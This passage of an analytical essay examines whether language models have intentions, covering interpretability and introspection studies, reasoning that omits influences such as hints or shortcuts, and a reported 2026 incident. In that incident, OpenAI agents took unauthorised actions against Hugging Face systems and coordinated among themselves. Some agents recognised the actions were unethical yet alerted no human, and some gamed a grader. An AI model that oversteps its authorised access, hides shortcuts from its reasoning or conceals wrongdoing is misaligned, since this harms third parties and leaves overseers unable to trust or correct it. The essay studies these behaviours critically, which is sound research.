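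These probes looked for the position of a goal that the researchers had chosen. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Xu and Rivera, suggests the more ambitious step of training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness itself. In small artificial environments, researchers can optimise some policies for a reward, produce others by choosing actions at random, and train a classifier to tell them apart. This is difficult to do for real language models, because nobody has one set of models known to have goals and another known to have none. If researchers label models by their behaviour, the classifier will have every weakness of the behavioural tests, and if they label them by how they were trained, it may learn to recognise a training method instead of goal-directedness.

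### Five marks of an intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has compared states inside language models with human intentions. He explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams* that he took five properties philosophers associate with intentions, several of them from Bratman, and asked to what extent two kinds of internal state have them.

The first kind is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a prompt lists "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small" and then gives "up", a language model usually answers "down". Todd and colleagues identified the few attention heads that mattered most for such a task, averaged each head's output over many examples and summed the averages. When they put the resulting vector into the model while it processed a new word, such as "common", the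 model produced the opposite, "rare", with no examples in the prompt. Other vectors made it translate a word into Spanish or name a country's capital.

The second kind is the output feature, which makes a certain output more likely. The feature for "rabbit" in the poem is an example.

| Mark | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge leads him to put it there, while a belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit what is already there | Both kinds of state help to produce the behaviour they represent |
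| Distant outcomes | He can intend to retire in thirty years | Some states concern words at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | He can intend to get a well-paid job without knowing which | A state can represent "give the opposite" without specifying a word |
| Commitment | He settles on one option and does not reconsider without good reason | Several competing options can be active and influence the result |
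| A place in planning | He looks for means and rules out plans that conflict with this one | A planned word shapes the words before it but does not fully rule out its rivals |

Williams thinks the first mark is present at least in the sense that these states cause the right behaviour. He is less sure that causing this behaviour is their function, which a teleological account would also require. In pretraining, a model only predicts text that people have already written, so a state that later steers its writing might have been useful in training for a different reason. Later training gives a better case, because the model writes its own replies and receives feedback on them. A state's role may also change within a conversation. While the model is reading a long prompt, it isn't writing anything, so a state active then may only describe what the user wants.

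Ward (2026) argues that describing the states that direct a system's behavior as representations helps to explain how the system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions. The "rabbit" feature fits this description to some extent, since many different lines can lead to the same last word. Function vectors fit it less well than one might expect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the two vectors were almost unrelated. A model that intended to give the opposite of a word should have that aim whether or not the question offers a list of answers. Opielka et al. also identified "concept vectors", which stay more stable when the format changes.

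Williams finds the clearest difference between the model and people in commitment. After the model had read the line about the carrot, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active and affected what it wrote. The software then picked each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt might produce "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and another ending in the rest. The model's features seem to favour one ending without settling on it. Williams suspects that this lack of commitment may be lasting in current architectures, because a bias towards a good answer is usually enough for the tasks they learn.

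However, different endings in different runs are weak evidence that the model has not settled on one. The man who likes two bookshops equally might choose one today and the other tomorrow, and still be committed to today's choice. At the end of the first line, the model may still be doing the equivalent of deliberating, so the better test is whether the other options remain active after it has begun the second line. If "habit" kept its influence until the model reached "starving", this would be much better evidence that the model had not settled on "rabbit".

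The fifth mark, a place in planning, is partly present. In the poem, a feature for rhyming with "it" activated features for words that would rhyme, which looks like finding means to an end. The planned word then shaped the rest of the line. Williams regards this as fairly strong evidence. But planning "rabbit" only makes the model less likely to write towards "habit", whereas an intention in Bratman's sense would rule that out, so the weakness in commitment carries over to planning. The evidence is also narrower than for the other marks, because the research on function vectors did not examine how one vector affects another.

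### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, accept that this research is useful but doubt that it can identify beliefs or intentions without much more evidence about behaviour. They borrow an argument from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers have to see birds fly first, and then ask what feathers contribute.

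They apply this to belief using Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may doubt that her client is innocent but accept his innocence for the purposes of the trial. She builds her case on it, draws conclusions from it and makes sure that it fits everything else she says. Finding a state with these effects in a language model would not show whether it was a belief or only an acceptance. We could test the lawyer by changing what is at stake without changing the evidence. If she would not let the same client look after her children, she never believed him innocent. A probe that seems to detect truth may likewise be detecting what experts widely believe.

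Their objection to Williams is that a fallback plan can affect how someone acts without weakening their commitment to the main plan. A woman travelling to a wedding might choose a slower route because, if she misses her train, another leaves an hour later, yet she is entirely committed to taking the first. The model's "habit" feature could be a similar fallback, in which case its influence on the line would be a sign of good planning rather than weak commitment. We can't tell from a single poem which explanation is right.

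Friedman and Duede recommend observing models in many settings, with different instructions, prompts, tools and amounts of earlier conversation. They cite, as one example, a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues that asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the issue or read about it. Friedman and Duede point out that this is useful to know whether or not the models have beliefs.

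Behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model has intentions, because a model playing someone who has changed her mind would make the same choices as one that had changed its own. More varied tests make look-up of the kind Block imagined less likely, but behaviour alone cannot strictly exclude either look-up or role play. Results like Jenner and colleagues' are better evidence against look-up, because a table that paired positions with moves would contain nothing about h4 to alter.

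Examining a network's internals helps more in ruling out look-up than in ruling out role play. Andreas's encyclopedia network represented what its imaginary authors believed, and a model writing the part of a thief would presumably represent the thief's plan. If researchers found that plan with a probe and changed it, the story would change, but this would not show that the model wanted to steal anything. They would have to test whether the same state also guides the model's actions when it plays other characters, or when it has real tools and no story to tell.

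Both this and the question of the fallback rhyme need internal and behavioural evidence together. An experimenter could tell the model in some conversations that the user may suddenly ask for a poem without animals, and in others that the user loves rabbits, then measure how active the "habit" feature is throughout the line. If "habit" is a fallback, the feature should stay active mainly in the first kind of conversation, where the user might rule out "rabbit". If the model has failed to settle on a word, the feature should be about equally active in both.

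## What systems say about their own reasons

If someone asks a model whether it had settled on "rabbit", its answer is evidence only if it would probably have answered differently had its reasons been different. This is doubtful, because language models learned from text in which people constantly explain themselves, so they can supply a suitable reason for almost anything. Developers also train them in how to describe themselves. A chatbot that has learned to write "I did it because I wanted to help" may write it regardless of what guided its behaviour.

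### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their choices, and give whatever reason seems plausible. In some experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. A language model could also give plausible reasons for its choices without any access to its own workings.

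Anscombe held that people know their own intentions without observation. A woman filling a kettle doesn't have to watch her hands to know that she is making tea, though she might notice from them that she is nervous. This is compatible with the stocking experiment, where the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice but surely knew that they were trying to pick the best pair. Stating a purpose also tends to commit a person to pursuing it. If the kettle is broken, the woman will probably look for a saucepan. Models follow through on their statements less dependably. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure its blocks again and then built the tower without doing so.

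### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because it is part of the model's input when it produces the answer. Researchers can test this by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern.

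Those models had not learned to reason at length, so researchers at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, yet Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

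The absence of a reason from the text is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Claude did or did not use a hint, and that Claude never mentions a hint it has not used. If the reasoning is silent, the probability that Claude used one falls only to

0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.43

A mention would settle the matter.

Training can make a model's silence about its reasons even less informative. Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.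 The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2).

In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, a model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often as training went on. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was losing interest in shortcuts. The same problem affects chatbots' statements about themselves, since developers often reward some self-descriptions over others.

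### Planting a concept and asking about it

It is hard to check a model's report about its own state without knowing what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's activations when a user asked it about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations in a different conversation. He had told the model that he might plant a thought in this way, and asked whether it detected one.

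At the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It had to report noticing something before it named the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. None of the models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 trials without a planted concept, so the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, and a "yes" is at least six or seven times as likely with a planted concept as without one. Because the model misses four concepts in five, a "no" is only weak evidence that no concept was planted.

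To test whether the planted concepts made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey planted them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. He found no increase in "yes" answers. When he asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

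Lindsey stresses that models' ability to detect planted concepts is highly unreliable, that he tried only a few prompts, and that training does not include planted concepts. The planted activations may also represent something in the model besides the intended word. He did not show directly that the model represents its own state as a thought, and he suspects that several narrow mechanisms produce the results rather than a general ability to introspect. Even a correct report can include invented details. For example, a model might correctly detect a concept related to shouting and add that it feels "overly intense", which the experiment cannot check.

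Noticing "bread" also doesn't show that a model can explain its own behaviour. Two other studies that Lindsey describes test this more directly. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options by giving randomly selected weights to their features. The model could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing its choices. Because the weights were random, it could not have inferred them from what usually matters to people. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. These reports concern tendencies that training had recently instilled, so they may not show that a model can report why it made a particular choice.

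### Disowning a word

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model reads a sentence and has to give the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually reply that it was an accident.

They could reach this conclusion by looking back at the sentence and judging that "bread" was an odd response, as any outsider could. They could also consult the activations from before the answer, which already favoured certain words. To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the activations for the sentence and left the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Planting the concept only after the word had appeared had no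 similar effect. The model was evidently using its earlier state to judge whether the word was its own.

This parallels Anscombe's view, because the model did not rely only on observing what it had apparently said. But the state covers one word and may only be a prediction of it. The model was also wrong, since the experimenter had written "bread". People make similar mistakes. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. In the model's case, Lindsey could show that the mistaken report depended on an internal state.

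### What a model can report and use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for everything that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position t in the text would affect the final layer at that position or any later one, t′. They averaged the effect over 1,000 samples of text:

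J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The Jacobian lens is a tool that uses J to identify which words a given set of activations tends to make the model say, now or later. In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote neither.

This reportable part accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the activations for a typical concept, but the model's reports depend almost entirely on it. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, it chose soccer, and when they swapped soccer for rugby in the activations, it answered "Rugby". Swapping only the reportable part of a concept brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. The smaller effect disappeared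 when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the reportable part.

The model also uses the reportable part to reason. Removing it hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable, but ruined performance on questions that needed several steps of unwritten reasoning. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. Written reasoning can therefore help the model reach an answer, even though it often leaves out things that influenced that answer.

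Much of what controls a model's writing lies outside the part of its internal state that it can report. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss a clear example from research that Anthropic invited them to comment on. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the reportable part. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Someone who relied on its report would have been wrong about what was guiding its writing.

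Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest reportable contents while models described their own experience. The models still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same happened when they described how a person might feel on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The models' descriptions of themselves and of people therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms, which fits the role-play account.

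In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without an interruption, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the contents that training had made it able to report. This suggests that what a model is prepared to say about its reasons can affect what it does.

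The invited experts were impressed but had reservations. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that conscious information in the brain enters a shared "workspace", regard the study as a landmark. But they point out that the model has no body or lasting memory of its conversations, so its sense of self is likely to be very different from a person's. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these form a single connected system, and the lens can miss concepts that do not correspond to a single token. They remain highly uncertain whether the models have conscious experiences.

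Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory. His team reproduced several of the findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team had made mistakes. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and wrongly detect others. In a model trained to write malicious code, for example, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". These words are a good reason to investigate, but the lens might also show them in a model that was only processing text about a trick.

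### Checking a stated reason

Suppose the language agent in the imaginary archive uses the command "tarn" and explains that it needs to unlock some files. The explanation alone is weak evidence, because almost anyone who read the agent's instructions could have guessed the reason. It becomes more credible if the agent stops using the command once the files are open and switches to a different one when "tarn" stops working. Researchers could then alter the agent's internal representation of what it needs. If its explanation and its next command both change to match, they probably depend on the same state. If only the explanation changes, as with the Spanish passage, it does not reveal what controls the agent's actions.

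Agreement of this kind would be good evidence that the agent had not made up its reason afterwards. It would be weaker evidence against role play, because a model playing a thief might both explain the thief's plan and carry it out. An agent's stated reason can still help researchers decide what to test. If a model measures each block only once and says it wanted to finish quickly, they can give it unlimited time and see whether it still stops after one measurement.

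## Reports of agents at work and the dispute over how to describe them

Experimenters choose the situations in which they test a model, and a capable model may recognise that it is in an experiment. Language agents now work for hours on tasks that nobody designed to reveal their goals, and sometimes they do things that their developers neither asked for nor expected. The developers or outside investigators then write an account of what happened, similar to a doctor's case report, which describes one patient instead of comparing groups.

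A case report can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, in conditions closer to those that matter. But it has no control group, so if an agent deletes a log, the report cannot show whether it would still have done so if nobody were going to read the log. The behaviour may have happened only once, and readers rarely know how many uneventful sessions there were for each strange one. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride warned about thalidomide in a short letter to *The Lancet*. He wrote that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken it had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5 per cent of babies in general. Readers needed the second figure to judge how unusual his cases were.

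During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions against the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), their report, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, described the agents as recruiting one another, handing out assignments and sacrificing themselves for the group. A public argument followed, mostly about whether these were the right words.

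### Civilizations or programs

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident for general readers. He described three secret "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell, compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and wrote that agents became giddy with excitement. When critics objected, he replied that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts", meaning intention, motivation and collaboration. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes this reply and notes that the agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm". These words are weak evidence of intentions, because the agents learned them from people.

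The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of Seth's argument. Seth objected to claims that agents felt time passing, got excited or died. He argued that such language distracts from OpenAI's poor containment of the agents, makes it harder to understand why they acted as they did, and encourages people to demand rights for AI. He also denied that agents assume or want anything, and compared an agent following its code to water running downhill.

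Seth's view about feelings is well supported, since a transcript full of exclamation marks could come from an agent that felt excited or from one that had learned how excited people write. He had already argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Goedecke replies in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) that this is a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious, but that it doesn't justify Seth's view that conscious machines are vanishingly unlikely.

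Most theories of desire do not require consciousness, so whether agents want anything is a separate question from whether they are conscious. In *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the chance that AI is sentient is vanishingly small, yet largely agrees with those who describe its intentions in human terms.

The comparison with water also leaves out how a thing responds to an obstacle, which William James used in 1890 to distinguish Romeo from iron filings. The filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if someone puts a card over the magnet, the filings just press against the card, while Romeo soon finds a way around or over a wall. To find out which of them an agent resembles, we have to see what it does when something blocks its way, because knowing that it runs on code does not tell us.

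People with the same employer could take different sides. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) contrasts two philosophers at Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are.

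### Who is responsible

Other critics worried more about who would be blamed. A week after OpenAI announced the incident, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) warned that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) argued that the real danger was inadequate safeguards, and an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* blamed human decisions for the breach. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had begun inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warned that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up supplying the company with its defence.

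Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, gives this criticism a philosophical basis by borrowing Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. Salvaggio often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful, but he criticizes the view, which he thinks is fashionable in the technology industry, that no other explanation is worth pursuing. He objects that this view ignores the people who chose the model's training and decided what it could do. He also draws on Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* for the idea that language models separate language from thought, and argues that readers who meet fluent language invent a speaker. But he rejects the opposite extreme too, because a machine whose text runs programs acts on the world whether or not it has intentions.

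The design stance has difficulty with accidents because it predicts that a system will do what its makers designed it to do, and OpenAI did not design its agents to attack Hugging Face. Knowing what training rewarded is more useful here. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by Axios, argued that there was no evil intent, since the agents were only solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. That may well explain where their behaviour came from, but it does not show that they had no goal. A woman who is competitive because her parents rewarded her for winning can still want to win.

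Goedecke does not think that describing agents in human terms excuses anyone. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, he points out, people could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the interns had minds. This answers the logical point, but Salvaggio and Nguyen also worry about how readers and officials will react. The limited evidence on this is mixed. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people who was responsible for a picture made with AI. When the researchers described the program as an agent instead of a tool, participants assigned less responsibility to the artist who had used it but more to the technologist who had developed it. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so it is unclear whether such wording would lead people to blame it more or less.

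### Whether human terms predict better

Goedecke argues mainly that expecting agents to behave roughly like people makes their actions easier to predict. He accepts that two descriptions fit the facts: the agents decided to work together to reach their goals, or their training had conditioned algorithms to take certain actions. But someone who expects roughly human behavior will not be surprised that some agents planned while others carried out the plans, that some gave up their own chances for the group, or that a few argued and refused. Each of these needs a separate explanation if the agents are thought of as ordinary programs. Goedecke says that describing agents in human terms need not involve any claim about what goes on inside them. People say that Amazon wants something, or that Hamlet fears moving too rashly, without thinking that a company or a fictional character has a mind.

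One weakness of this argument is that Goedecke chose his examples after the event. The comparison with people also makes predictions that failed. If several hundred people were planning something they recognised as wrong, we would expect at least one of them to tell somebody. The investigators found that many agents noticed they were acting unethically, but none of these agents tried to alert a human. Some human groups do keep secrets well, but if "human-like" covers both informing and complete silence, it predicts very little about whether agents will report wrongdoing, which is important for safety.

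Goedecke adds that people who expected human-like AI had predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models train on what people write about AI. The agents may have acted as predicted partly because their training data contained the predictions.

Shalizi and Farrell (2026), *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, offers a rival description based on a similar thought. Farrell (2026), *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains that they compare AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander, expanded to include a vast amount of practical knowledge and able to act out their own story. On this account, agents might recruit volunteers for a dangerous mission because that happens in stories about dangerous missions. Goedecke says in a footnote that anyone who expects a "stochastic parrot" trained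 on human text to behave like a human already accepts his view.

He may be right that the two accounts differ little in predicting what agents usually do. But they should predict different behavior when the story no longer serves the goal. An agent that wants the group to succeed should stop making noble gestures once they no longer help anyone, while an agent that is acting out a story about heroes should continue, much as the agent in the maze sometimes collected a key when there was no door.

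### Descriptions that predict something

Raphaël Millière, who has argued that current training gives models only shallow dispositions, took a position between the two camps. He thinks some intentional descriptions are worth keeping because they summarise a lot of behaviour briefly and lead to testable predictions, while others only add drama.

His criterion works well for the agents' mistake about their test. They expected the grader to check how they had reached their answers, but MINT Research reports that OpenAI never ran such a check. An essay in the newsletter Contraptions, which its publisher wrote with the help of AI, points out that the agents had already found a way to get answers that the real grader would accept, yet kept working for days to satisfy the check they imagined. Attributing the false belief to them lets an observer explain these efforts together as means of passing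 the test, instead of listing them one by one as seemingly pointless acts.

This description also makes the risky prediction that the agents would have stopped had they known how OpenAI actually graded them. Agents that wanted access to other companies' systems for its own sake would have carried on. The prediction applies the counterfactual definition of intention to a real case, and testing it would separate two goals that investigators have good reason to distinguish. Other phrases from the dispute do less well by the same criterion.

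| Description | A prediction that would test it |
|---|---|
| The agents believed the grader would check their methods | They would stop once they learned that it checked only their answers |
| The agents cheated | They would hide how they got an answer mainly when they expected someone to look |
| An agent sacrificed itself for the others | It would do so even when it had a good chance of succeeding alone |
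| An agent was giddy with excitement | None, unless the excitement would change what it did next |
| The agents formed a civilization | None beyond those that follow from "they shared notes and divided up the work" |

The case for calling this "sacrifice" depends on what the volunteers had to lose, which dramatic accounts tend to leave out. Contraptions reports that agents looking for volunteers sought out those with little of their budget left. An agent that had already lost its chance of passing would have given up nothing by helping, so investigators should compare how often agents volunteered when they had a lot to lose with how often they did when they had little.

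Another objection to "cheating" is that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects both that word and "hacking" for this reason. The missing restrictions explain how the agents were able to act as they did, but whether they cheated depends on whether they recognised a rule and tried to get around it.

Contraptions compares the dramatic descriptions to the daydreams of Walter Mitty, the James Thurber character who passes a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. Agents did leave notes that later agents used, which resembles inheritance, but readers add loyalty, ambition and death, though nothing in the notes supports them. The essay finds a subtler form of this among people who already expected AI to become dangerous. They could treat a correct guess by the agents as a sign of sophisticated reasoning,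 and an incorrect guess as equally sophisticated because a well-designed test would have included the check. If neither result could count against the theory, the agents' guesses are not evidence for it.

A word that fails Millière's criterion could still meet it later. Someone who insisted on "civilization" could predict that newcomers would follow the group's rules without knowing the reasons for them, and would keep following them after those reasons no longer applied. If the prediction came true, it would justify using the word. It would not prove that the description is literally true, since role play could produce the same behaviour.

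### The ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They thought research on scheming risked repeating these mistakes.

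In the most famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Nobody could tell from a single occasion whether she had made a new compound word or had named the water and then the bird.

Herbert Terrace began studying another chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that an ape could make sentences. In 1979 he and his colleagues concluded that Nim could not. Nim had produced thousands of combinations of signs, but the longer ones mostly repeated the same few signs. His longest had sixteen signs but used only "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". When Terrace's team studied the videotapes, they saw that Nim often copied signs his teacher had just made. The teachers had not noticed how much they were prompting him.

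Someone who reads an agent's transcript can make both mistakes. A striking line may be one of thousands, and its wording may come from the instructions or from another agent's message. An agent that writes "we must help the collective" just after reading an appeal to do so may be echoing the appeal, as Nim echoed his trainers. Many experiments on scheming have the same problem when the prompt strongly hints at what the model should do.

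There are two good replies to Summerfield and colleagues, though. The first is that one clear case is enough to show that agents can do a dangerous thing, however rarely they do it. This argument is sound about risk but weaker about intention, because agents could do equal damage without having any intentions. The second is that AI researchers can run controls that were never possible with apes. Nobody could erase Washoe's memory of the swan and show it to her again, but a developer that has saved an agent's transcript can repeatedly restart a copy from any point in it.

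Research on apes also improved once experimenters took more care. In the late 1980s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave a bonobo called Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many too odd for him to have learned a routine for them. In a large share of the trials the speaker was out of his sight, and the people with him wore headphones so they could not give him clues. He carried out about 72 per cent correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. This was far better evidence than an anecdote. It showed that he understood requests, though not that he could make sentences.

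### What an incident report would need to contain

A report on an incident should give the agents' full instructions and describe what their training rewarded. Contraptions cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who points out that OpenAI had launched unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards. If developers have trained agents to persist and work together, persistence and teamwork are weak evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve.

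The report also needs a denominator. About 1,200 agents took part, but their number means little unless readers know how many others had the same opportunity and ignored it. Nor do 1,200 agents amount to 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* puts the share that came from a single internal model at about 95 per cent, and the agents were also reading one another's messages. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a sample is worth with the formula

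n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them. Even if the correlation were only 0.05, 1,200 agents would be worth about 20 independent ones.

Investigators should tell readers how they picked their examples, and ideally they would pick them at random. METR's team had too many transcripts to read in the time available, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. According to Contraptions, METR warned that these AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have led to anecdotes that made the agents being studied look more impressive or better coordinated than they were. One remedy would be to rewrite a sample of the transcripts in neutral language, keeping the actions but removing the exclamations, and see whether readers who don't know the story still identify the same goals.

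Investigators can make some comparisons from the record alone. Contraptions describes an agent that had recognised the action against Hugging Face as unauthorised but joined in when another agent posted a go-ahead. One such case is another anecdote, but if investigators collected every case in which an agent hesitated, they could compare the agents that then saw a go-ahead with those that did not, and find out how much the messages influenced what agents did.

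The most informative addition would be a set of replays, in which developers restart a hundred copies of an agent from the same moment in a sealed environment and tell them truthfully that the grader looks only at answers. Another hundred copies would receive an equally long message about something irrelevant. If 90 of the first hundred stopped and only 10 of the second, that would strongly support the description that Millière singled out. If most of the first hundred carried on, either the agents had some other goal or they did not believe the message. Developers could make disbelief less likely by instilling the belief through training instead of a message. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives models contrasting beliefs to test whether they seek reward.

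Outside researchers cannot do this without OpenAI's help because the internal model is not public. One expert told Scientific American that he would like the company to share more details so that other scientists could see for themselves what had happened.
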